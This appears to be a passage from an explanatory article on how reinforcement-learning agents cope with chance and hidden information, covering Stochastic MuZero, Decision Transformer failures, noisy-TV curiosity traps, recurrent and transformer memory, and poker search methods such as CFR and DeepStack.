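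Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero in Go and clearly beat it in 2048. Accounts differ on how it compares with other 2048 programs. Schrittwieser, one of its developers, says it outperformed the best earlier agents, which were given the game's exact rules for placing new tiles. The review *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts its average score at about 510,000 points and describes this as comparable to other learning algorithms. Even if Stochastic MuZero only equalled other programs, it lost little by having to learn the randomness.

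In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the "Grandmaster" setting of GNU Backgammon with a much smaller search. Looking three moves ahead means examining about 3.5 million positions (20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20), because there are about 20 legal moves per turn and 21 possible rolls between turns. Stochastic MuZero also kept getting stronger as it searched more.

Both games suit the method because each has a short list of possible chance outcomes. A car on a wet road can slide any distance in any direction, which a fixed set of codes can only approximate. Schrittwieser suggests that the method could also treat hidden cards as chance, but the player sees the whole board in all three of these games.

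### Mistaking luck for skill

Some methods learn from records of past episodes instead of planning. The best known is the Decision Transformer, a network that receives the current state, some recent history and the return, which is the total reward still to come in the episode. It learns to predict the action the recorded agent took. To use it, someone specifies a high return, and the network outputs the action that usually preceded such a return in the records. If the records contain some excellent play, specifying a high return should reproduce it.

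When outcomes depend on chance, a network asked for a high return may copy actions that succeeded only by luck. Suppose there is one decision, where a safe action always returns 5 and a gamble returns +10 or −10 with equal probability. The records contain 100 episodes of each, so about 50 gambles won and 50 lost. A user who wants the best possible result asks for a return of 10. Every episode with that return was a gamble, so the network gambles every time and gets 0 on average, while the safe action would have returned 5. More records would not fix this, because the network has correctly learned what agents did before they received 10. A method that estimated the value of each action would average the wins and losses and choose the safe action.

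In this example the user could simply ask for 5. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a case where no request works. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and another gamble never pays exactly 1. If the records contain all three actions equally often, two-thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 took the safe action and a third took the gamble. A network that asks for 1 therefore averages

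1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 ≈ −0.17

Asking for any other return is worse, because the safe action never produced one.

Paster and colleagues prove when this kind of training is reliable. Assuming unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly, the policy consistently reaches a target if and only if, in the records,

Pr(next states | actions, target reached) = Pr(next states | actions)

Selecting the episodes that reached the target must not change the apparent odds of the environment. In the first example, a target return of 10 fails this test because the gamble wins in every selected episode but only half the time in reality.

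Their fix, called ESPER, first sorts the recorded episodes into groups. A network assigns the groups so that an episode's group helps to predict the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. Lucky and unlucky episodes with the same behaviour should then end up in the same group. ESPER replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains the policy on these averages. In the first example, the gambles would all be labelled 0 and the safe choices 5, so asking for the highest available label gives the safe action.

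On the three-action problem, the Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, and ESPER achieved the maximum of 1. In a simplified 2048, where the only goal was to make a 128 tile, the Decision Transformer succeeded 57% of the time and ESPER 81%. Conservative Q-Learning, an existing method that estimates values, got a perfect score on the three-action problem and 70% in 2048. ESPER also led in Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglected one column, with an average of 0.99 out of 1. The size of its lead over the Decision Transformer is uncertain because Paster and colleagues give the Decision Transformer's best result as 0.8 in a table and 0.2 in the text.

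In 2048, the Decision Transformer performed no differently when trained on all five million frames than on 5% of them. The flaw had gone largely unnoticed because most benchmarks for learning from records, including the Atari games, were deterministic or nearly so. ESPER, however, needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can depend heavily on training settings. The tests were small, and Paster and colleagues designed them to expose the flaw.

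### Curiosity and the noisy television

When random actions are unlikely to reach a distant reward, as with the combination lock, one remedy is to reward the agent for exploring. In curiosity-driven learning, a second network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent receives an extra reward equal to the prediction error. Unfamiliar places are hard to predict, so the agent goes there. As the predictor learns, the extra reward shrinks and the agent moves on to other unfamiliar places.

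In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 environments with this reward alone. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games without receiving the game score. Losing a life sends the player back to a familiar starting point, so curious agents learned to stay alive.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck when randomness keeps the error from shrinking. Suppose a television shows a black or a white screen with equal probability, which the predictor represents as 0 or 1. The best prediction is 1/2, and its squared error is 1/4 every time, however long the predictor trains. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward for watching forever is 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 25. If the exit of a maze gives a reward of 1, an agent that adds the two kinds of reward together has no reason to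 leave the television.

Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the last room. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The researchers had seen no such effect in their experiments on existing games, which isn't surprising given how little randomness most Atari games contain.

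Researchers have known about the problem since 1991, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the attempts to fix it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed early on that the agent be rewarded for a fall in the prediction error instead of for the error itself. Pure noise then brings no reward, because the predictor never gets better at predicting it. Another approach is to predict only the features of the scene that the agent can influence. This works for a television that changes by itself, but not if the agent has a remote control, because pressing the button then causes the unpredictable change. A third option is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and leave that part out of the reward.

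*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) uses a method much like Stochastic MuZero's encoder. After each step, a network receives the outcome and summarises the part nobody could have predicted. The predictor receives this summary as an extra input, and only its remaining error counts as novelty.

Another fix is to reward the agent for changes in prediction error, as *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proposes. Turning to face the television raises the error and earns a reward, but turning away lowers it and brings a penalty of about the same size, so the agent can't keep earning rewards by continuing to watch. Whether other fixes work can depend on what the television shows. A reward for novelty may stop an agent from watching a screen that flips between a few pictures, yet leave it stuck in front of one that always shows new pictures.

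### Why dice did not stop TD-Gammon

Tesauro's backgammon program, by contrast, learned well despite the dice. He trained one network on an expert's moves in a large collection of positions, and another only by having it play thousands of games against itself. The self-taught network began with essentially random moves but eventually played better than the expert-trained one. A later version, TD-Gammon, added some hand-designed inputs and by 1995 played at the level of the world's best humans.

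It used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each position towards the value of the position that follows it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

A good roll raises the estimate and a bad roll lowers it. Because the step size α is small, such as 0.1, the estimate settles near the average over rolls, which the Decision Transformer fails to take.

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair doubted that TD-Gammon's success came from its learning method. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), they pointed out that the method had not led to similar breakthroughs in other games. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they used a much cruder method on a network with 4,000 weights. They started with every weight at zero, made small random changes to produce a challenger, and adjusted the network whenever the challenger won. This worked "rather well", and they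 attributed the success to peculiarities of backgammon that keep self-play from settling on a poor strategy.

Dice are plausibly part of the explanation. Two copies of a program that always plays its top-rated move would play the same game of Go over and over, and could settle into a narrow style in which neither exploits the other's mistakes. In backgammon, four rolls can come out in 21⁴, or 194,481, different ways, so even such a program meets a wide variety of positions. AlphaZero, which plays games without dice, has to create some of that variety by randomising its own moves. But dice also let a weaker challenger win by luck.

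In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) replied that Pollack and Blair's network was substantially weaker than his own from 1992. He tested his networks against Pubeval, a benchmark backgammon program. He suggested that Pollack and Blair's cruder method had learned only a linear approximation to good play, which scores a position by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each feature of the board.

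The two positions are compatible, since backgammon may allow a weak method to make progress while a better one still gets much further. Neither side's comparison isolates the effect of the dice, because all the networks learned the same game with the same dice.

### Random environments in 2026

In their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues describe how researchers have moved from pursuing high scores in deterministic games to using environments that a program generates afresh, as SMACv2 does with its armies. They also warn that agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark can fail badly after minor changes to the environment. Randomising the training environment helps only with the kinds of variation that its designers included.

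Search with separate nodes for decisions and chance has become a practical tool. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a version called Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, which aims to make training more efficient. The paper uses the trained program mainly to measure how hard a random puzzle game is, rather than to test how well the program copes with chance.

Researchers are still working on the noisy television problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement and tests it on a grid of 30 × 30 squares. Each square in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each visit to a square in the right half produces a new random pattern. A perfect predictor would guess 1/2 for every random pixel and still have an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07, but its error in the left half could fall to zero.

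The comparison includes agents that seek high prediction error, agents that seek squares they have rarely visited, and agents that wander. Each agent has 35,000 steps, and the score is the predictor's remaining error on the 450 squares it can learn. An agent that spends most of its steps watching random pixels has fewer left for those squares.

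## How do networks act on what they cannot see?

Networks usually need memory to handle hidden information, though not to handle chance alone. They commonly use one of four kinds: a stack of recent observations, a vector that they update at every step, a window of the past that a transformer reads, or an explicit belief about the hidden state.

### The T-maze

In a small test called the T-maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal shows whether the reward will be up or down at the other end. The signal disappears when the agent leaves the first square. In the version that Tao and colleagues use, the correct turn at the junction gives a reward of 4 and the wrong turn gives −0.1. An agent without memory can only guess, so it averages a reward of 1.95 before discounting, while an agent that remembers the signal gets 4 every time.

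A stack combines the last few observations into a single input for the network. If the corridor is 10 squares long, a stack of four observations no longer contains the signal long before the junction. A stack of a dozen would be enough, but a longer corridor would need a longer stack and therefore a larger input.

A recurrent network keeps a memory vector m, a list of numbers that it updates after every observation o and action a:

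m(t) = f(o(t), a(t), m(t−1))

In the T-maze, one of these numbers could be +1 for "up" and −1 for "down". The network has to set that number on the first square, leave it unchanged along the corridor and use it at the junction. The two most popular designs, the LSTM and the GRU, have learned gates that control how much of the old memory the network keeps at each step.

A transformer doesn't need to copy the signal forward. It takes in a window of past observations and computes how much weight to give each one, so at the junction it can put nearly all the weight on the first square. This works only while the first square is still inside the window. A variant called Transformer-XL extends its reach by storing some of its internal results from the previous stretch of observations. (Language-model agents also have a limited window, and many keep written notes to get around it.)

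An agent with an explicit belief starts at a probability of 0.5 for "up". The signal changes this to 1 or 0, and the probability stays there because the corridor looks the same in both cases.

A recurrent network can easily remember one signal, but learning to do so is harder. Training works backwards from the junction, calculating how a small change to the memory at each earlier step would have affected the result. To save computation, programmers usually stop this calculation after a fixed number of steps. If it stops before reaching the first square, training has no direct way to connect the signal with the reward. Storing the signal also doesn't help until the network uses it at the junction, which it can't do until the signal is in its memory.

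### From stacked frames to recurrent networks

DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, used a stack of four frames as input. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) found no game that remained partially observable with four frames among the 49 that DeepMind had tested. They therefore made Flickering Pong, in which each frame has a 50% chance of being blank. A player needs at least two visible frames to tell which way the ball is moving. A stack of four has fewer than two visible frames about 31% of the time, and a stack of ten about 1% of the time.

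The network DRQN replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM and received only one frame per step. It was trained over ten steps at a time and compared with a DQN that received a stack of ten frames, so both had the same history to learn from. DRQN played Flickering Pong well, even though no single frame shows the ball's speed. Some units in its LSTM learned to respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall or the agent missing it.

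On nine ordinary Atari games, the recurrent network, DRQN, was about as good overall as the frame-stacking network. It scored 2,875 against 519 in Frostbite but 3,269 against 6,923 in Beam Rider. When the researchers trained both networks on normal games and then tested them on flickering versions, DRQN kept more of its original score. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that a recurrent network has no systematic advantage in learning a game when the stack covers the same history, but adapts better if the quality of the observations later changes.

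For several years, recurrent networks appeared to do worse than algorithms designed for particular kinds of hidden information. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, found that poor implementation caused much of this gap. With a carefully chosen architecture and settings, their recurrent network learned faster and reached better final results than the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

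### Transformers and credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions were responsible for a reward. It is easy to confuse with memory because both connect the present to the distant past. An agent in a T-maze needs memory of the signal to choose the correct turn. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent also needs credit assignment to learn that walking down the corridor was worthwhile.

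*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) measures memory and credit assignment in steps. A policy's memory length is how many steps back an observation can still affect its choice of action. The credit assignment length is how many steps pass before the total reward from the best action exceeds the total from any other action. This length is 1 if an action is rewarded immediately, and 500 if the only reward comes at the end of a 500-step task.

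Most earlier versions of the T-maze required the agent both to remember a signal for a long time and to learn from a long-delayed reward, so a failure could have had either cause. The researchers built one version that rewards every correct action immediately but requires the agent to remember the signal until the end. In another version, the agent first has to make a detour to find the signal, and the detour is rewarded only at the end.

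Transformers handled tasks that required memory of up to 1,500 steps, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment. They also did poorly on some complex tasks with only short-term dependencies.

A transformer provides a direct path from the current decision to any observation in its window, but credit assignment depends mostly on the learning algorithm. One-step temporal-difference updates carry the effect of a reward back one step at a time. A reward 500 steps away therefore needs 500 such updates to reach the first action, whatever kind of network stores the values.

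The same study estimates both lengths for about 30 existing tasks. Some are much less demanding than they sound. In one group of simulated robots with hidden speeds, which Ni had used in the earlier work on recurrent networks, the best policy needs only two steps of memory, so success there is little evidence of how a network would handle a corridor of 1,500 squares.

### A network that computes its own belief

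Designers can build the belief update into a network instead of leaving the network to learn how to track the state. Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, did this for a simulated robot that has a map of a building but doesn't know its position on it. One part of the network stores the probability that the robot is in each square, and updates these probabilities after each move and sensor reading. The update is the same as in the corridor example, but written as network layers. The network learns the movement and sensor probabilities from demonstrations.

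A second part plans. For every square s and action a, it computes Q(s, a), the value of taking a if the robot knew it was in s. It then averages over the belief:

q(a) = Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

The network trained on routes through 10,000 random buildings and was tested in 500 new ones. On maps of 30 × 30 squares, it reached the goal 98.6% of the time, compared with 19.4% for a standard image network with an LSTM. Replacing only the network's belief update with an LSTM cut its success rate to 22.2%. But when training and testing took place in the same building, every network succeeded at least 97% of the time. The LSTM could learn its way around one building, but it did not learn a general method for working out where it was.

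The built-in belief requires people to define the possible states in advance, and the planner has to go through all of them. This is practical for squares on a map but not for camera images. Some programs that search in games with hidden information also use beliefs and have a similar problem with size.

### Do ordinary recurrent networks learn beliefs?

A memory vector can contain the same information as a belief without looking like one. In the Tiger problem, an agent could simply count growls, adding 1 for each growl on the left and subtracting 1 for each on the right. If the count is k, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

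0.85ᵏ ÷ (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ)

The count therefore determines the belief exactly, even though the agent never calculates a probability. Researchers looking for a belief inside a network have to test whether its memory contains this information in any form.

Lambrechts and Bolland (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks only to estimate the value of actions and never showed them a belief. They measured the mutual information between the networks' memory vectors and correctly computed beliefs, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. During training, the memory vectors still came to contain more information about the beliefs that mattered for good decisions and less about irrelevant parts of the state. Networks with higher mutual information also earned more reward.

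This is good evidence that training for reward can produce something like a belief, limited to what the task requires. It is weaker evidence about how the networks choose actions, because a memory can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. A stronger test would change the part of the memory that represents the belief and check whether the action changes accordingly.

### Training with extra information

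Programmers who train an agent in a simulator can use the full state during training even if the finished agent will never see it. One approach is to train a teacher that sees the full state, then train a student to copy the teacher's actions from its own observations alone. In the T-maze, a teacher that sees the signal at every step walks to the junction and turns the correct way. The student sees the signal only once, but it has a correct action to copy at every step, so it doesn't have to find the reward by trial and error. It can match the teacher because its past observations include the signal.

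Copying a teacher fails when the student would have to act differently from the teacher to get the information it lacks. In the Tiger problem, a teacher that can see the tiger opens the safe door immediately and never listens. To a student that sees only closed doors, the teacher seems to choose at random. Copying it gives an average reward of −45 per round, and more demonstrations won't help because none of them includes listening. The same problem arises in the T-maze where the agent has to go and look for the signal, since the teacher would never make the detour.

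Another approach gives the extra information to a value network, which is used only during training, to estimate the agent's future reward. This can make learning much less noisy. Suppose the agent hears two growls on the left, opens the right-hand door, and finds the tiger there. A value network given the tiger's location would have predicted the −100, so training would not treat the bad luck as a bad decision. The acting network still learns from the results of its own actions, so it can find out that listening is useful.

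However, the value network should also receive the agent's history. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so a value network given only the tiger's position would output the same value before and after listening. With one-step updates, listening would then look like a waste of 1 point.

The planning part of QMDP-net has a similar flaw, because it values each action as if the robot will know the state from the next step onward. If the Tiger problem had a "wait" action that carried no penalty and gave no information, the planner would wait forever, because the future would look equally good after waiting and after listening, but listening carries a penalty of 1. On Hallway2, a standard navigation task that exposes this weakness, the original QMDP planner succeeded only 37.3% of the time, even though it had the correct model.

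QMDP-net reached 82.9% on the same task, although it learned from that planner's demonstrations. Karkus and colleagues trained it only on demonstrations that reached the goal, and the network learned an inaccurate model of the building that partly compensated for the flaw in its planning. When they included the failed demonstrations, it did no better than the planner.

### When does a better score mean better memory?

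A network with memory may score higher for reasons unrelated to remembering. Tao and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots, using a common benchmark that hides either the positions or the speeds of the robot's joints. They compared a recurrent network that received the reduced information with a memoryless network that received all of it. The recurrent network scored higher in most comparisons, including on two robots called Ant and Walker when it received positions but not speeds. The memoryless network should have had the advantage, since its observations left nothing important to remember.

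Hidden information can't explain that result. A recurrent network has a different structure, which may be easier to train on these tasks. An older study that credited memory when a recurrent network beat a memoryless one on this benchmark may therefore have measured something other than the benefit of memory. A fair comparison uses the same type of network with and without the hidden information.

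Tao and colleagues turned this into a requirement for benchmarks. An environment is "memory-improvable" if an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, when everything else is about equal. The gap between the two shows how much an agent could gain from memory. If there is no gap, either the hidden information doesn't matter or another difficulty is limiting both agents.

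The researchers' Battleship environment has a 10 × 10 grid and four ships that occupy 14 squares. Each shot costs 1 point, and sinking all the ships earns 100. An agent that could see the ships would need 14 shots and score about 86. One that fired at random would need about 94 shots on average and score about 6. The software prevents even agents without memory from firing at the same square twice. Because no amount of memory can reveal the ships, the researchers used as their target the average score of a strategy that calculates where the ships are likely to be from all past hits and misses, rather than 86.

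The POBAX benchmark suite contains environments that passed this test, including the T-maze and a survival game that hides the player's inventory. In RockSample, a rover explores a grid with 11 or 15 rocks, earning 10 points for sampling a good one and losing 10 for a bad one. It can check a rock from a distance, and the reading is always right at close range but only 75% reliable from the far side of the grid. The rover has to decide which rocks to check and from how far away, and then remember the results.

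The three methods with memory were a standard recurrent network, a version of it with extra training for hidden state, and a Transformer-XL. All three beat the agent without memory but fell short of the agent with more information. The comparison leaves out a third, larger maze because it also made the goal hard to find in the first place, and none of the methods could solve it.

The results also conflict with some earlier findings, including results from the POPGym benchmark that suggested memory doesn't help in games such as Battleship. Tao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training settings, which many earlier studies had left at their defaults. In one of their mazes, running 256 copies of the environment in parallel generally worked better than running 64, even with the same total experience.

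Older claims about whether memory helps are therefore doubtful if the researchers did not check the settings and the type of network. The test for memory improvability is also affected by these choices. A gap can appear or disappear with different settings, so it depends on both the environment and the training method.

### Memory for tasks chosen later

Most of these agents learn one task at a time. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first learns from a large set of recorded movements without rewards. Someone then specifies a task by attaching rewards to a few of the recorded situations, and the agent has to perform it without further training. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, point out that hidden information can make the agent misjudge what state it is in and can also make it misunderstand which task the rewards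 describe.

They tested three simulated robots. In the "flickering" condition, the observation was missing 20% of the time, and in the "noisy" condition the researchers added random noise to it. The recurrent network was a GRU that read 32 steps of history. These are the scores across all tasks:

| Robot and condition | No memory | Stack of four | Recurrent | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, flickering | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
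| Quadruped, noisy | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Walker, flickering | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Walker, noisy | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |
| Cheetah, flickering | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |
| Cheetah, noisy | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |

The recurrent network nearly closed the gap on Quadruped but did no better than the much simpler stack on Walker. On Cheetah, the agent without memory had the highest average of the three. Its lead over the recurrent network was tiny in the flickering condition and only slightly larger than the typical variation between training runs in the noisy one. The full-state agent scored more than twice as high, so better information could have helped a lot, but neither kind of memory produced that improvement.

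Jeen and colleagues also hid changes in the robot's body from the agent. They trained agents on robots with half or one and a half times the normal mass and damping, then tested them on robots with twice the normal values. On Quadruped, the agent without memory scored 333 and the recurrent agent, which has memory, scored 704. Memory helps because the agent can only tell how heavy the robot is from the robot's response to recent actions.

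Replacing the GRU with a transformer on flickering Walker lowered performance, and training collapsed when the parts that judge the state and the task both used transformers. This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' finding that transformers can remember for 1,500 steps, because a longer memory helps little when there are only 32 steps of history, and the GRU was easier to train. The comparison also matched the networks by memory size rather than by number of weights, and a much larger transformer might do better.

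### Guessing where an opponent is going

In a competitive game, the most useful hidden fact may be the opponent's goal. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) tests this in a game where two players collect food on an 11 × 11 grid with walls, and each sees only 2 or 5 squares in any direction. The learning agent is a version of DQN, and one variant adds a transformer that takes up to 50 past observations and produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading.

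To train the transformer, the software looks up after each game which food the opponent reached next and uses that as the correct answer for the preceding moves. It takes these answers from the full state, so this is another case of training with information that the agent doesn't have during play. The researchers had to train the transformer before the main network. When both started from scratch, the early maps were useless, and the main network learned to ignore them permanently.

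On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, equal players would get 3.5 each. The table shows how many more pieces per game the agent with the transformer collected than the agent without it. The figures in brackets are for the same agent when the researchers replaced its map of the opponent's goals with zeros.

| Opponent | Sees 2 squares | Sees 5 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest food (used in training) | +0.64 (−0.47) | +0.41 (−0.07) |
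| Picks food at random (new to the agent) | +0.31 (−0.37) | +0.52 (+0.28) |
| Sees everything and tries to block the agent | +0.12 (−0.26) | +0.02 (−0.10) |

Guessing the goal helped against opponents that were looking for food but made almost no difference against the blocker, whose goal depended on what the agent was about to do. On a second map with food packed closely together, guessing added at most 0.23 pieces wherever the ordinary agent had trained well, because losing one piece mattered little when another was nearby. The zeros probably exaggerate the importance of the guesses, since training never included an empty map. With only three training runs per setting, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

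The agents in the table learned from rewards up to three steps ahead. With one-step updates, which slow credit assignment, the ordinary agent often failed to learn properly. In one setting, all three of its runs ended with less than half an equal share of the food. The agent with the transformer never failed in this way, and it still outperformed the ordinary agent when the map was all zeros. The transformer's main benefit in these cases was more stable training.

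The comparison doesn't show that guessing goals caused the improvement, because the ordinary agent had no access to the 50 past observations. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge this, and another of their experiments suggests that simpler memory accounts for part of it. They gave both agents a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were. When the agents could see 5 squares and had no estimate, the transformer agent collected an average of 0.96 more pieces than the ordinary agent against the same training opponent. With the estimate, this lead fell to 0.04, because the ordinary agent improved and the transformer agent got worse. When the agents could see only 2 squares, the estimate reduced the lead from 0.90 to 0.60.

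## How does look-ahead search work when information is hidden?

Chess programs search by working backwards from the values of future positions. This fails when players hide information from each other, because a position no longer has one fixed value. Poker programs handled this by considering every hand that either player might hold, but that takes too much computation in games that hide much more than two cards.

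### Rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, demonstrate the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The winner takes 1 point from the loser, or 2 points if either player chose scissors. These are the first player's points:

| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
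| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Anyone who always makes the same move loses to an opponent who notices. Good play therefore requires a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move. The best one here is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move has the same average result:

- rock: −0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0
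- paper: 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0
- scissors: −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 0

If both players use this mixture, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average, apart from any disadvantage built into the rules. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perfect defence". The guarantee is much weaker with three or more players.

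Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the extra amount the strategy loses, on average, to an opponent who knows the strategy and replies perfectly. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1 point per game. Choosing each move a third of the time, which is correct in the ordinary game, loses an average of 1/3 of a point per game to an opponent who always plays rock.

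Now suppose the first player chooses a move and hides it until the second player has chosen. The game is the same, but it now has the form of a search tree. A chess-style search that looks one move deep tries rock, paper and scissors and looks up the equilibrium value of each resulting position. All three values are 0, so the search cannot find the 40-40-20 mixture and may choose rock every time. The zeros are correct only while the opponent keeps playing the equilibrium strategy, and an opponent facing constant rock would switch to paper.

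The second player cannot tell the three positions apart, so they form an information set, a group of positions that look the same to a player given everything that player has seen. A strategy has to give each action the same probability at every position in an information set.

### Guessing the hidden cards

One shortcut is to deal the opponent a random hand that fits the evidence, search as if all the cards were face up, repeat this for many hands, and choose the move with the best average. This ignores information sets. In the dice game from the section on randomness, the player could either take 6 points or roll a die and bet on "high" or "low", with 10 points for a correct bet. Suppose the die now stays under a cup until after the bet. For every guessed roll, the search finds the winning bet, so the program values rolling at 10 and passes up the 6 points. Rolling is worth only 5, because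 the player can't see the die before betting.

The program planned to bet high in some positions and low in others, although the player could not tell those positions apart. It also had no reason to bluff or gather information, because nothing was hidden in any of its searches.

Tracking probabilities, as in the Tiger problem, avoids this mistake but leads to another, because an opponent, unlike the tiger, can respond to the agent's policy. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the doubled-stakes game. Suppose the second player calculates that the first plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. If these probabilities are fixed, always playing paper is a best reply. But if the first player expects this, they can switch to scissors and win 2 points a game. Researchers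 call a search "unsafe" if it relies on a fixed guess about how the opponent has played.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs find their mixed strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. It is a form of self-play that works as follows:

1. At every information set, both players start with all actions equally likely.
2. The program calculates what each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy.
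3. It subtracts what the player's current mixture earns. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that action, and the program adds it to a running total.
4. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. Actions with negative totals get probability zero. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely again.
5. After many rounds, the answer is the average of all the strategies used along the way.

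In the doubled-stakes game, both players start by playing each move a third of the time. Rock would earn 1/3 against this, paper −1/3 and scissors 0, so only rock has positive regret and both players choose it in round two. Paper would have beaten rock, so in round three they play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. In round four they play only paper, which scissors would have beaten. The players keep adjusting to each other, but their average strategies approach 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

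In a longer game, each information set has its own totals. The program weights each position in the set by how likely chance and the opponent were to lead there, ignoring the probability of the player's own moves. The values are called "counterfactual" because they assume the player was trying to reach this point.

CFR needs no neural network. A faster version called CFR+ played a key part in solving two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes. Schmid and colleagues describe limit hold'em as the largest game with hidden information solved by then. No-limit hold'em, which allows almost any bet, is far too large to solve this way, so programs simplify the game in advance, search during play, or both.

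### Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory opening bet.

Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 by 147 ± 77 of these units (a 95% interval). For the first half of a hand, it looked up its strategy in a table that had taken millions of processor-core hours to compute. After that, it calculated a more detailed strategy and updated it as the hand went on. These searches always ran to the end of the hand, where the rules decide the winnings, so they didn't need estimated values for unfinished positions.

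DeepStack, from the same year, searched only a limited distance ahead and used deep networks to estimate the value of positions beyond that. The networks took in the probability of every hand that either player might hold, and estimated a value for each hand. To avoid unsafe search, DeepStack gave the opponent an imaginary choice at the start of the search, between playing on and leaving with the amount that the previous plan would have allowed. The new plan then couldn't rely on the opponent rarely holding a certain hand, because the opponent could choose to play on with exactly that hand.

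DeepStack defeated human professionals, but Brown and colleagues objected in 2018 that those players did not specialize in the two-player game. They added that DeepStack had never been shown to beat earlier top programs, despite more than a million core hours of training. Two of them, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, had built the rival program Libratus, but the objection about the opponents is fair.

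Their own alternative lets the opponent choose a strategy for the rest of the game when the search reaches its limit. In the doubled-stakes game, the choices could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". The first player then needs a mixture that doesn't lose on average to any of them, and only 40-40-20 qualifies. The opponent must make the same choice throughout an information set, because otherwise the choice could depend on the hidden move. Poker has too many strategies to offer them all, but ten choices after the first betting round and four after the second worked well.

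The researchers tested this in a program called Modicum against two champions of the Annual Computer Poker Competition:

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| No search during play | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with a choice of opponent strategies | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

The rock-paper-scissors example shows that search with a single value can fail completely, but in poker, adding it eliminated most of Modicum's losses to Baby Tartanian8. Modicum's strategy took only 700 core hours to compute, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8.

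Modicum estimated the values after the second betting round by simulating the rest of the hand. When a neural network replaced these simulations, the program lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10. The network had only two hidden layers of 64 units so that it could run quickly on an ordinary processor. A larger one might have done better.

Pluribus used the same kind of search to beat elite professionals in multiplayer poker in 2019. Neither Libratus nor Pluribus used deep networks, so their success shows that search can handle hidden cards but is not evidence that deep learning can.

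### Turning beliefs into positions

To learn from its own searches, as AlphaZero does, a poker program needs a kind of position that has a fixed value.

Brown and colleagues explain the solution with a simple card game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, which makes 52 × 3 = 156 numbers. The referee looks at the player's card and picks an action at random using the probabilities for that card.

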